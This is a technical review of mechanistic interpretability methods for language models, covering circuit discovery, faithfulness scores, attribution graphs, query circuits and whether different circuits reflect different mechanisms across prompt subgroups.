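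The highest of several scores is usually higher than a single score, even if the circuits differ only by chance. Faithfulness can also exceed 1, so the highest score may belong to a circuit that overshoots the model rather than the one that matches it best. Each random group contains some prompts from every task, so its circuit is probably a mixed circuit that works on all of them. The researchers therefore use best-of-K only to check that the circuits cover the test prompts.

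In a table of faithfulness scores with one row per circuit and one column per test prompt, each data-driven circuit scored high on prompts from its own task and near zero on the others, so the high scores formed clear blocks. The random circuits had similar scores on all prompts.

Within a single task, the results were less consistent. The method separated the prompts in all seven pairs where transfer failed in both directions, and in four of these the circuits also formed a clear block pattern. For the other pairs, the scores of the data-driven circuits weren't consistently more structured than those of random circuits. The method thus works best where the circuits differ most, and there is little evidence that it can find subtler differences.

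The groups often followed the versions only in part:

- In entity binding, the first and last positions mostly got groups of their own, while the six middle positions were mixed together.
- Prompts that separated the boxes with commas and prompts that used full stops ended up in the same groups in both Qwen and Llama.
- For IOI, the groups in GPT-2 small roughly followed name order, whereas ABBA and BABA prompts shared a group in Qwen and Llama.

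The division of prompts by name order in GPT-2 small agrees with the clusters that Franco and colleagues found with ACC++, which uses no corrupted prompts. Two methods with different sources of error are unlikely to divide the prompts the same way by chance.

However, prompts can divide cleanly into groups even when their circuits do the same thing. In Llama, the method perfectly separated sums of two numbers from sums of three, but the circuits for the two versions are interchangeable: both score 0.93 on sums of two numbers and 0.90 on sums of three. The separation may have reflected the length or layout of the prompts rather than how the model adds.

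### Noise in the scores

The groups are only as reliable as the scores used to form them, and gradient-based scores for a single prompt are noisy. To measure how much this affects finished circuits, Méloux and colleagues resampled the same prompts with replacement and repeated the search. The resulting circuits had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.56 across the models and tasks they tested. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

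Paraphrasing the prompts changed the circuits less than resampling did, with an average similarity of 0.80. In GPT-2 small, the distribution of similarities between resampled circuits sometimes had several peaks, as if the circuits fell into distinct families, even though every sample came from the same pool of prompts. A few connections close to the cutoff could produce this pattern, so families of circuits can appear without corresponding families of prompts.

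The per-prompt scores do carry some real information, though. When Wu and colleagues ranked the connections separately for each prompt, the rankings grouped by sentence template, which wouldn't happen if the scores were pure noise. They found this on IOI and Greater-Than as well as subject-verb agreement, in both GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M.

They used a scoring method of their own, CEAP, which could replace EAP-IG in the first step of the grouping procedure. EAP-IG gives equal weight to the gradient at every step from the corrupted to the clean input, while CEAP weights each gradient by how far the activation moved in that step:

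- EAP-IG score = total change in the activation × average gradient
- CEAP score = sum over steps of (gradient × change in the activation during that step)

Suppose an activation rises by 1 in the first of two steps, where the gradient is 2, and does not change in the second, where the gradient is 0. EAP-IG multiplies the total change by the average gradient, which gives 1 × 1 = 1. CEAP multiplies the change in each step by that step's gradient and adds the results, which gives 2 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 2, the amount the output changed through this activation. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search on four separate samples of 1,000 prompts, the circuits CEAP found overlapped with each other at least as much as those EAP-IG found, and often more.

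A researcher could also check the groups by rescoring each prompt with a different corrupted version. Prompts that change groups when only the corruption changes probably don't belong to a stable subgroup.

### The number of groups

In the tests on single tasks, Rai and colleagues set K to the true number of versions because the automatic rule divided the prompts too finely, typically into ten groups when there were only two or three versions. The comparison with random groups is still fair, because those groups had the same K and the method still had to determine which prompts belonged together. But a researcher with a new dataset wouldn't know the right number, and the published results show only what the method can do when someone supplies it.

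Using too many groups can split a single mechanism and make each circuit's scores noisier, because each is averaged over fewer prompts. With too few groups, different mechanisms can still be mixed in one circuit, which the method is meant to avoid. There may be no single right number if the mechanism changes gradually. In Qwen, the circuits for neighbouring positions in entity binding overlap more than those for distant positions, but k-means still has to divide them into separate groups.

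The rule would be easier to judge on a model whose mechanisms are already known. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* uses such a control, a task that a model has learned to solve by two separate routes.

### Assigning new prompts

A set of circuits is only useful for a new prompt if the researcher knows which one applies. Best-of-K avoids this problem by trying every circuit and comparing each one's output with the full model's on that prompt. A researcher could instead score the new prompt's connections and choose the nearest group, but this requires a suitable corrupted prompt and assigns a group even to a prompt unlike any in the dataset. Rai and colleagues leave open how to choose a circuit for a new prompt and how to describe a group whose prompts share no obvious property.

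Wu and colleagues doubt that any list of groups could be complete, because the same task can be worded in countless ways and there is no principled way to tell which wordings share a circuit. They also took a circuit found on one sentence and patched it on another. It should have made plural verbs more likely, but the model became more likely to use a singular verb.

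## Attribution graphs for single prompts

A researcher who explains one prompt at a time doesn't need a list of groups. Anthropic published a method for this in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the internal features that led the model to its next token on one prompt and of how those features affected each other.

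### Building an attribution graph

Individual neurons in an MLP block often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that imitates the MLP blocks using features that are inactive most of the time. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder predicts an MLP block's output from its input, so it can replace the block. "Cross-layer" means each feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can add to the output of the MLP blocks in that layer and all later ones. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

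Putting the transcoder in place of all the MLP blocks gives a replacement model, which is only a rough copy. Ameisen and colleagues tested one for a smaller, 18-layer model, using prompts on which that model was right but not very confident. The two models agreed on the most likely next token 50% of the time. To study a single prompt, the researchers correct the replacement model so that it matches the original exactly:

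1. They run the original model on the prompt and store its attention weights and the factors it uses to rescale the residual stream.
2. They run the replacement model with these values held fixed.
3. Wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real MLP output, they add the difference back as an "error node". Error nodes affect other nodes but have no inputs of their own, and researchers can't interpret them.

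With attention and rescaling fixed, features affect each other linearly. The contribution of feature s to feature t is

contribution(s → t) = a_s × w(s → t)

where a_s is the activity of s, and w is the combined strength of all the direct routes from s to t, including routes through attention heads. The contributions to a feature add up to its total input. Suppose a feature for Texas receives 4 from features for Dallas, 1 from features for the word "state" and −0.5 from an error node. Its input is 4.5, and most of that comes from Dallas. Attribution patching also relies on linearity, but there it is an approximation, whereas here it is exact for the corrected replacement model. The method also needs no corrupted prompt.

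Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the researchers prune the graph. They rescale the connections into each node so that their absolute sizes add up to 1, and define the strength of a path as the product of its connections. If A is the matrix of rescaled connections, the influence of every node on every other, along paths of any length, is

A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

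Pruning an attribution graph keeps the nodes and connections that most influence the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and lowers the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by about 20%. The number of nodes left depends on the chosen cutoff. For one prompt about an acronym, a lenient cutoff left 236 nodes and the default left 55.

Finally, a researcher groups related features by hand into "supernodes", such as all the features for Texas, and tests the resulting account by changing those features in the original model.

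### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues begin with an unfinished sentence that asks for the capital of whichever state Dallas is in. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly continues it with "Austin". The graph suggests that the model works out the state first:

- Features for "Dallas" activate features for Texas.
- Features for "capital" activate features that promote the names of capitals in general.
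- The Texas features and the general capital features together activate features that promote "Austin".

A shortcut operates alongside this two-step route.

To test the account, the researchers suppressed one supernode at a time. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened the Texas features and the features that promote "Austin". It left the general capital features largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened the general capital features but not the Texas ones. When they suppressed the general capital features directly, the model's completions were no longer capitals.

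They also made a graph for the same question about Oakland and found the same layout, with California in place of Texas. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

An average over many factual prompts would lose the middle step. Suppose a researcher averaged each feature's effect over 50 such prompts, one for each state, and the Texas features mattered only on the prompt about Dallas. Their mean effect would be 2% of their effect on that prompt, with a coefficient of variation of 7. The "capital" features would keep their full strength because they act on all 50 prompts. The averaged graph would therefore connect "capital" to the output with no state in between, even though every prompt had that step. If the dataset also included questions about sports and birthplaces, the average effect of the "capital"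 features would shrink too.

If the same MLP blocks look up every state, their average effect in a heatmap stays high, but the heatmap doesn't show that they supply Texas on one prompt and California on another. The average also wouldn't show whether the model relies more on the shortcut for some cities than for others.

### What a graph leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and they say even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

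The largest gap is that graphs don't explain attention. The method holds attention weights fixed, so a graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why it moved. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model continues with "Sally". The graph links the earlier "Sally" to the answer but does not show that the model attended to it because the word before it was also "Aunt".

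Attribution graphs for IOI prompts would probably have the same limitation. A graph for the sentence about Mary and John could link "Mary" to the output but leave out how the S-inhibition heads direct the name movers to that token. The differences that Franco and colleagues found between ABBA and BABA prompts with ACC++ are mostly in this kind of interaction between heads.

The replacement model may also reach the same output as the original model through a different mechanism. To check this, Ameisen and colleagues perturbed the original model and the corrected replacement model in the same way. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The influence of one feature on another in the graph predicted fairly well how much ablating the first feature affected the second in the original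 model, with a rank correlation of 0.72.

Some of the intervention tests are weaker than they look, because the patching technique prevents indirect effects up to a chosen layer. Features before that layer therefore respond as the graph predicts by construction. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's output.

In the graph for a malware request with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused. Graphs also show only active features by default. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for a familiar name suppress "can't answer" features, so a default graph for a question about Michael Jordan would leave out the suppressed features.

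Reading a graph also takes time. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2025) say that a graph for a short factual prompt in Gemma-2-2B has 600 to 5,000 features, and they cite an estimate that an experienced person needs about two hours to read one. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) automates the labelling and grouping of features, but the grouping doesn't account for where the features are in the model or how they affect each other.

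### Comparing graphs across prompts

Two graphs can look different even if the model handles both prompts the same way. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" but found no feature that was active on all of them. The transcoder had divided "about to say 'during'" into narrower features, each active on only some of the prompts, and larger transcoders tended to have narrower features. Comparing individual features would therefore make the twelve prompts seem to have less in common than they do.

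Pruning can exaggerate differences too. Lindsey and colleagues asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of 27 features in the supernodes they considered multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 of those appeared in all three pruned graphs. The other 10 may have mattered less on the prompts whose graphs omitted them, or they may have fallen just below the cutoff.

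Grouping features by role makes it easier to compare prompts that use different features. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library for making attribution graphs with open models. Birardi and Paulo made such graphs for Gemma-2-2B on 50 questions about state capitals. They tested each feature on four or five short sentences, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin", and used fixed rules to assign it a role based on the words that activated it.

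They then tried swapping every state for every other, as Lindsey and colleagues had done with Texas and California. The model gave the new state's capital on 72.8% of 2,450 ordered pairs, compared with 0.7% for random features and 4.2% for features chosen only for their influence in the graph. This suggests different features play equivalent roles on different prompts.

The 72.8% success rate counts only the best result for each pair from several combinations of features and intervention strengths. With one fixed combination and strength, the success rate was 31.4%. Some of the swaps also amplified features that promote the new capital, which could produce that answer even if the model didn't normally work out the state first.

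Combining graphs raises the problem of averaging again, but researchers can choose which prompts enter the average. To estimate how strongly one feature usually drives another, Ameisen and colleagues weight each context by the activity of the target feature:

average connection = V × E[a_s a_t] / E[a_t]

Here V is the fixed weight between the two features, excluding routes through attention heads, and E is the average over contexts. Suppose the source is active at 3 on 20 prompts out of 100, and the target is active at 1 on the same 20. The source's ordinary average is 0.6, like the invented Head B's mean effect, but its weighted average is 3, because the 80 prompts on which the target is inactive don't count. The weighted average handles suppression badly, because when one feature suppresses another completely, the target's activity is zero and the prompt isn't counted.

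*ADAG* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) uses a similar idea to group neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For each pair of neurons, it compares the input words that activate them and the output words they promote on each prompt. It then averages the similarity only over prompts where both neurons are in the graph. If two neurons appear together on one prompt out of 50 and have a similarity of 0.9 there, their average is 0.9 rather than 0.018. This keeps high similarity between neurons that rarely appear together from being diluted, but the score for a pair that appears together only once is based on a single prompt.

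Arora and colleagues also used differences between prompts as evidence. In one prompt, a user in a hurry has five leftover pills and has forgotten which to take, and the model sometimes recommends taking all five. Another team had tested 150 variants of this prompt and found that the share of harmful replies ranged from 0% to 88.5%. Arora and colleagues made a graph for every variant, sorted the neurons into 20 groups and compared each group's contribution with the rate of harmful advice.

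A group that responds to the word "ridiculous" in the user's complaint had a correlation of 0.71 with harmful advice, and a group that responds to "pills" had a correlation of −0.70. Interventions on the original prompt supported both correlations. Harmful replies rose from 28% to 90% when the researchers doubled the first group's activity, and to 88% when they silenced the second, although silencing the second also made more replies incoherent. Averaging over the variants would have removed the variation that revealed these two groups.

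In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trace attribution graphs back from a probe instead of from the next token. A probe is a simple classifier that detects a concept, such as toxicity, from the model's activations. The graphs for different prompts shared a core of features and differed mainly at the periphery.

*Circuit-Diff* includes a tool that pools a feature's score over rephrasings of the same fact, though its makers haven't evaluated it. The pooling rule affects which features stand out. One possible rule is a power mean, which raises the scores to some power, averages them and takes the corresponding root. High powers favour features that are strong on one phrasing, and low powers favour features that recur across phrasings. The invented Heads A and B both have an ordinary mean of 0.6, but a power of 2 gives 0.6 for A and 1.34 for B, and a power of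 ½ gives 0.6 and 0.12.

### Query circuits

The query circuits of Wu and Barez also explain one prompt at a time, but they consist of the original model's own heads, MLP blocks and connections. They don't use a transcoder, so they avoid the risk of describing a replacement model. But they need a corrupted version of each prompt, and their parts are much coarser than features.

Wu and Barez wanted the method to work on ordinary questions as well as simple tasks like IOI. They tested it on MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, using Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Performance is the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the three wrong ones. The usual measure of faithfulness is the fraction recovered:

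r = (circuit − corrupted) / (model − corrupted)

This is unstable on single questions because the denominator can be small or even negative. The model may do well on a corrupted question simply because it prefers the letter of the right option. Here are two of the paper's examples:

| | Model, clean question | Model, corrupted question | Circuit, clean question | r | Normalized Deviation Faithfulness |
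|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250,000 connections | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.32 | 0.68 |
| 5,000 connections | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.57 | 0 |

In the first example, the model does worse on the clean question than on the corrupted one, and the circuit does even worse. As a result, r, the share of the model's performance that the circuit recovers, is 132%.

Normalized Deviation Faithfulness (NDF) is the bounded score described in the section on pooled circuits. It can be written in terms of r:

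NDF = 1 − min(|1 − r|, 1)

Any recovery below 0% or above 200% scores 0, but a given miss still lowers the score more when corruption changes the model's performance less. A circuit that misses by 0.12 scores 0 if corruption changes performance by 0.12, and 0.72 if corruption changes it by 0.43.

A circuit found from one MMLU question alone was usually poor. On astronomy questions, EAP-IG's circuits beat random ones only when they included about 100,000 of the model's 386,713 connections. Wu and Barez therefore chose the best of ten circuits, as they did for IOI, this time using nine GPT-4o rewordings of the question as the related prompts. With 5,000 connections, or 1.3% of the total, the selected circuits had an average NDF of 0.6. Circuits found from the original question alone needed about 200,000 connections to reach that level.

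Wu and Barez summarize this as recovering about 60% of the model's performance. More precisely, the circuit's error averaged 40% of the difference between the clean and corrupted questions, with any error above 100% counted as 100%.

The method selects one version's circuit without combining scores across versions, so using paraphrases doesn't by itself involve averaging. Wu and Barez also tried averaging the connection scores over the ten versions, but this did no better than using the original question alone. They suggest that averaging lowers the scores of connections that matter only for the original wording. So even an average over ten versions of one question may hide such connections, although ten may also be too few to remove much noise.

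As with best-of-K faithfulness, chance alone can raise the highest score, and the method uses the same question to select a circuit and to report its score. Adding paraphrases can raise the highest score but never lower it. A circuit could also score highest by producing the right output for the wrong reason.

Another experiment gives some evidence against that. Wu and Barez took 32 prompts on which GPT-2 small strongly favoured a stereotypical "he" or "she", and found ten circuits for each. They then removed the gender-related sparse autoencoder features they identified in the best and worst circuits, separately. This reduced the bias by an average of 0.81 logits for the best circuits and 0.23 for the worst. The reduction per feature removed was also larger for the best circuits, so their advantage didn't come just from containing more gender features. But even for the best circuits, removing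 the features reduced the difference in probability by only 0.063, from an average of 0.542.

The nine random prompts used for IOI could include both name orders, so recording which order each winning circuit came from would be useful. If the winning circuits for ABBA prompts came mostly from other ABBA prompts, that would support a real division between the orders, whereas an even split would make the differences between those circuits look more like noise.

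### Fine-grained features with averaged effects

Explaining a single prompt and using fine-grained features are separate choices. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built circuits from sparse autoencoder features the year before Anthropic published its attribution graphs, but they chose the features by their average effects across prompts.

| | One prompt | Averaged over prompts |
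|---|---|---|
| Heads, MLP blocks and their connections | Query circuits | Heatmaps and most pooled circuits |
| Features | Attribution graphs | Sparse feature circuits |

Marks and colleagues used gradients to estimate each feature's effect for each pair of prompts. If the prompts shared a template, they averaged the effects across prompts at each token position. Otherwise, they summed each prompt's effects across positions, then averaged the sums across prompts. They kept the features whose average effect exceeded a cutoff.

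The main test was subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a very small model. For example, "The athlete that the managers like" needs "does" rather than "do". Fewer than 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, while accounting for half of it took about 1,500 neurons.

The researchers found a separate circuit for each of four sentence structures instead of pooling them. The circuits for subjects separated from their verb by a relative clause or by a prepositional phrase overlapped significantly, but they overlapped less with the circuits for simple sentences and for agreement inside a relative clause. Within each structure, though, the researchers still averaged effects over sentences with different words.

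This caused a problem in the early layers, where features typically respond to particular words. A circuit chosen from sentences about athletes and managers might not contain the early features needed for a sentence about secretaries and cars. Marks and colleagues therefore measured faithfulness only from layer 2 onwards, which left the word-specific features out of the test.

Averaging can hide more when a model is divided into finer parts, because a narrow feature is active on fewer prompts than the MLP block that contains it. Li and Subramani found that features recur across prompts much less often than heads and blocks do. As with patching, though, a researcher could keep the per-prompt values, which Marks and colleagues' method computes before averaging.

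## Telling different mechanisms from different circuits

Two prompts can yield different circuits even if the model computes both answers in the same way. If several connections can do the same job, the search method may keep different ones each time. This is the main objection to treating different circuits as different mechanisms.

### How pruning chooses between redundant connections

ACDC, a widely used automated method, works backwards from the output and tests a model's connections one at a time. It replaces the activity each connection carries with activity from the corrupted prompt. If this changes the output by less than a set threshold, ACDC removes the connection permanently.

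Suppose connections P and Q carry the same information, either one is enough, and the threshold is 0.0006. ACDC tests P first:

| | Change from removing P | Decision | Change from then removing Q | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup 1 | 0.0005 | Remove P | 0.4 | Keep Q |
| Subgroup 2 | 0.0007 | Keep P | 0.0003 | Remove Q |

The two circuits share no connections, although the model uses P and Q in nearly the same way on both subgroups. A difference of 0.0002 decided the outcome. Each removal also affects later measurements, so one such choice can lead to others.

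### Copying rare and common words

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this objection in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. Their prompts contain five unrelated words, a target word, ten more unrelated words, and then the first five again. The model has to predict the target word next.

All the words in a prompt come from one of four frequency bands, except in a control condition that mixes words from all four. A word at the centre of the lowest band occurs about 2.4 times per million tokens of the models' training data, compared with 100 times for the highest band. The researchers matched the bands for word length. To corrupt a prompt, they replaced the five repeated words with random ones from the same band.

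They ran ACDC on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With five conditions and three fresh sets of prompts for each, this gave 75 circuits.

The circuits appeared to be specialized. In the largest model, only about 27% of a circuit's connections were shared across all five conditions. Circuits for rarer words were larger in four of the five models. They also transferred better. In the largest model, circuits from the two lower-frequency bands scored 92.1% on the two higher-frequency bands, compared with 71.7% in the other direction.

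Repeated ACDC searches within one word-frequency band produced circuits that differed almost as much as circuits from different bands. In the largest model, the average Jaccard similarity was 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands. Across all five models, similarity was 0.013 to 0.032 higher within a band. This gap was statistically reliable, so word frequency does influence which connections ACDC keeps, but it accounts for very little of the difference between any two circuits.

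### Whether the extra connections are specialized

To test whether the differences matter, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the connections shared by all five conditions and added the "band-specific" ones. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 0.756 on the band the added connections came from and by 0.733, or 97% as much, on the others. In every model, the gain on the other bands was at least 81% as large. Adding random connections raised accuracy by less than 0.03.

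The paper defines band-specific connections as those found in only one condition. However, the reported gains match the whole difference between the shared core and the full circuit. In the largest model, for example, that difference is 0.879 − 0.124 = 0.755. The connections added to the core therefore seem to include some shared by two, three or four conditions, which would help on several bands.

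A better test is to remove the connections that few conditions share and measure the remaining accuracy. The connections found in all five conditions recover only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy in the largest model. Adding those found in three or four conditions closes at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model above 70 million parameters, so connections found in only one or two conditions contribute almost nothing in those models.

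Chance could explain why the strictest core does so badly. If ACDC had an independent 80% chance of selecting an important connection in each condition, it would select that connection in all five conditions only 33% of the time, but in at least three of them 94% of the time.

The researchers also exchanged internal states between bands by patching the residual stream at the final position of one prompt into another. In the four larger models, the output switched to the first prompt's target at least 94% of the time, and exchanges between bands worked as well as exchanges within them.

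This is weaker evidence about how the model finds the target. The figures come from the layer where the exchange worked best, which was near the end in most models. By then the residual stream probably contains the answer, so patching it would transfer the answer regardless of how the model found it.

Circuits tested on their own band still had a small advantage in accuracy, between 0.016 and 0.029. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute it to ablating with corrupted activity, because it vanished when they used zeros instead and was no longer significant when they used averages. Neither result rules out a small real advantage. With zeros, the three largest models gave almost no correct answers, which left nothing to compare. With averages, the advantage in those models was larger, at 0.05 to 0.07, but less consistent.

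The pattern was similar on subject-verb agreement, with prompts such as "The curtains near the scaffold", which requires "are". Gains on other bands were 94% to 99% as large as gains on the same band, although one of the five models had a significant own-band advantage of 1.9 percentage points. Circuits for rarer words weren't consistently larger on this task.

In the copying task, the models' answers settled later for rare words (78% to 90% of the way through the layers) than for common ones (61% to 72%). A model can thus process two subgroups differently without a separate circuit for each.

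Another result supports the pruning explanation. When the researchers ranked all connections by their EAP-IG scores, those found in only one condition were mostly near or beyond the cutoff. In the largest model, their median rank was 3.25 times the size of the circuit. For a circuit of 2,000 connections, that would be 6,500th place, compared with about 780th for connections in the shared core.

### Testing connections or whole components

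Many studies use a more lenient test, which Bayat Makou and colleagues call source-level evaluation. It leaves all of a component's outgoing connections intact if at least one of them is in the circuit. Edge-level evaluation leaves intact only the connections that the search selected.

Suppose one circuit contains a connection from head A to head C, and another contains a connection from A to head D instead. Source-level evaluation keeps both connections when testing either circuit. The circuits then perform alike because each is tested with the connection it lacks, so the test can't show whether the difference matters.

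In the largest Pythia model, the core shared by all five conditions had an accuracy of 0.12 at edge level and about 0.97 at source level. A researcher who used only the source-level test would conclude that this core was nearly complete. They would miss that the model depends on further connections and that ACDC selects among them inconsistently.

### A control with two known rules

Finding no differences between frequency bands could also mean that the method can't detect real differences. To rule this out, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task in which a cue at the start of the prompt determines which of two rules applies. After six random tokens, the prompt repeats one of them. The model has to answer with the token that followed the repeated token the first time, or, under the other cue, ignore the prompt and answer from a memorized table.

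Seven of the ten models learned both rules. Before searching for circuits, the researchers checked whether the rules relied on different parts of the model. One model gave these accuracies:

| Ablated in the last three of four layers | Copying rule | Memorized rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Attention heads | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| MLP blocks | 0.99 | 0.20 |

Six of the seven models passed this check. In those models, the Jaccard similarity was 0.79 between circuits for the same rule and 0.21 between circuits for different rules. Connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other rule, with a ratio of −0.06, compared with at least 0.81 in the frequency experiments.

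The method can therefore detect two mechanisms that use different parts of a model. But this case is easy, and the researchers excluded the seventh model because its memorized rule also relied on attention. The control doesn't show that the method would separate mechanisms that share most of their heads, as the mechanisms for ABBA and BABA prompts would.

The study could also have missed a small own-band advantage. It had at least an 80% chance of detecting one only if the advantage was at least 0.013 to 0.026 in accuracy, depending on the model. These thresholds are approximate because the calculation treats 15 related comparisons as independent.

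ACDC also keeps or removes each connection at all token positions at once. If two bands used the same connection at different positions, a circuit from one band would still work on the other. In a follow-up check, the positions where shared connections mattered differed slightly between bands, but the check didn't test whether this affected performance. The study didn't examine features inside components, so it would miss cases where a head receives different signals on different prompts.

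### Many circuits for one task

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, deliberately searched for different circuits. Their method learns which connections to switch on, with a penalty for using too many. After finding one circuit, it searches again with an extra penalty for reusing the same connections. They test each circuit with everything else in the model set to zero.

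Two circuits found for IOI in GPT-2 small, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, both favoured the right name on every prompt. They shared only 96 connections, a Jaccard similarity of 4.1%. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. Across 20 searches, the circuits averaged 99.6% accuracy, but only 11 connections appeared in every circuit.

The circuits shared more heads and MLP blocks than connections. This fits the finding that large parts recur across prompts, since the same components can be connected in many ways.

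*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) had already shown this kind of ambiguity in networks small enough to check every possible circuit. In these networks, trained on simple logic functions, several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations.

Chen and colleagues conclude that a model contains many mechanisms for the same task, all active in normal use, but their own ablations give a reason to doubt this. The second IOI circuit can perform the task alone. Yet removing the first circuit lowers the model's accuracy to about 46%, no better than guessing, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections remain in place. A set of connections that can perform a task in isolation may therefore not be what the model relies on.

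The smallest circuit they found probably solves the task in a way the full model doesn't. It has three connections, from the input to the first MLP block, from there to head 10.7, and from that head to the output, and it favours the right name on 86.7% of prompts. Head 10.7 is a negative name mover, which usually works against the right answer in the full model. In the small circuit, it can't use the words to direct its attention, so it probably spreads its attention evenly and lowers the logit of the repeated name more because that name occurs twice.

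The choice of test also affects how many circuits qualify. With another search method, the lowest similarity between IOI circuits from repeated searches was 0.06 when the circuits only had to choose the right one of two names, and 0.34 when they had to match the model's probabilities for all tokens. Some of the alternative circuits qualify only because the two-name test is easy to pass.

Testing a circuit on other prompts is particularly important when it was found on a subgroup. When Chen and colleagues excluded the three connections, circuits for the full IOI dataset fell to 52.3% accuracy, but separate searches on ABBA and BABA prompts still found accurate circuits. They conclude that no connection is essential. However, a circuit that always favoured the first name would score 100% on ABBA prompts without doing IOI. Testing it on BABA prompts would reveal the shortcut.

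Chen and colleagues also offer a proof that alternative circuits exist, based on there being more possible circuits than distinguishable outputs. The proof treats a circuit as a subset of the outputs of GPT-2 small's 156 heads and MLP blocks, which allows about 10⁴⁷ circuits. If each prompt's output could take 1,000 distinguishable values, 16 prompts would allow 10⁴⁸ combinations, and the proof would no longer guarantee an alternative circuit. Defining circuits by individual connections instead would raise the limit to several hundred prompts. But the proof also assumes that the circuits' outputs stay close to the full model's, so the experiments are stronger evidence.

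### Word frequency compared with prompt structure

These results don't show that all differences between circuits are artefacts. The copying task follows the same rule for rare and common words, so there was little reason to expect separate mechanisms. Name order gives more reason to expect them, because the word "and" can mark only the second name. Franco and colleagues also found their clusters with a method that doesn't prune connections across the whole model, although they didn't test whether circuits from one cluster work on another.

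Studies that compare different tasks find larger differences. In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026), circuits for language and arithmetic overlapped little and did poorly on each other's tasks. Circuits for sums written in numerals and sums written in words were more alike, so changing the surface form of a prompt affects the circuit less than changing what the model has to compute.

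But a change in structure doesn't always require a different mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues removed the ten unrelated words from the middle of their copying prompts. In Pythia-160M, the circuits for the short and standard prompts had a Jaccard similarity of only 0.54, but on average they scored 96.7% as well on each other's prompts as on their own. This average hides a weaker result in one direction, where the short-prompt circuit scored 80.4% on standard prompts, compared with 92.4% for the standard-prompt circuit.

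Low overlap between circuits is, on its own, weak evidence of different mechanisms in any of these studies. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, average similarities for variants of a single task range from 0.30 to 0.66. Much of that range is also seen when the search is repeated on the same frequency band. The paper's stronger evidence is that some circuits fail on each other's prompts.

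Circuits can also overlap heavily when the mechanisms differ. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, EAP-IG selected exactly the same heads and MLP blocks for IOI and true-or-false logic in the Gemma 2 models, though the two tasks require different computations.

### Checking the circuits and the subgroups

A researcher who finds different circuits for two subgroups can use six checks to see whether the difference is real. The first three test whether the difference is reliable.

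The researcher should first repeat the circuit discovery on the same prompts, to rule out instability in the search as the cause of differences between circuits. ACDC gave different circuits even when Bayat Makou and colleagues ran it twice on identical data, and Chen and colleagues changed its results by reordering the heads within each layer. The researcher should then repeat the search on fresh prompts from each subgroup. Circuits for different subgroups should overlap less with each other than the circuits from these repeats do. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend at least three runs, or at least five for models with a billion parameters or more, and keeping only the connections that appear in most runs.

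Measuring the effects by exact patching rules out errors in gradient-based scores, which may be larger for one subgroup than for the other. On the copying task, EAP-IG circuits recovered only 2% to 15% of the larger models' accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79% to 99%.

Defining the subgroups on one half of the data and testing them on the other rules out a division that merely fits the prompts used to create it. Suppose a head's effects are random scatter with a standard deviation of 1. Splitting the prompts into those with high and low effects gives two groups whose means differ by about 1.6, even with no real subgroups. The researcher therefore needs a rule, such as name order, that assigns new prompts to a subgroup without using the effect being tested. If the rule doesn't track a real difference, the gap will disappear on the second half.

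### The two-by-two ablation

**Ablate each subgroup's components on both subgroups.** This fourth check tests whether the difference between the circuits matters to the model. The researcher takes the components found only for subgroup X and those found only for subgroup Y, and ablates each set on new prompts of both kinds. Here are two invented results, given as the fall in the logit difference:

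| | Real difference: X prompts | Real difference: Y prompts | False difference: X prompts | False difference: Y prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate X's components | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Ablate Y's components | 0.3 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

In the real case, each set of components matters mainly for its own subgroup. In the false case, ablating either set does more harm on X prompts, by the same margin, because X prompts are easier to disrupt. X's components also matter more than Y's on both kinds of prompt. The top row alone could therefore make X's components look specialized.

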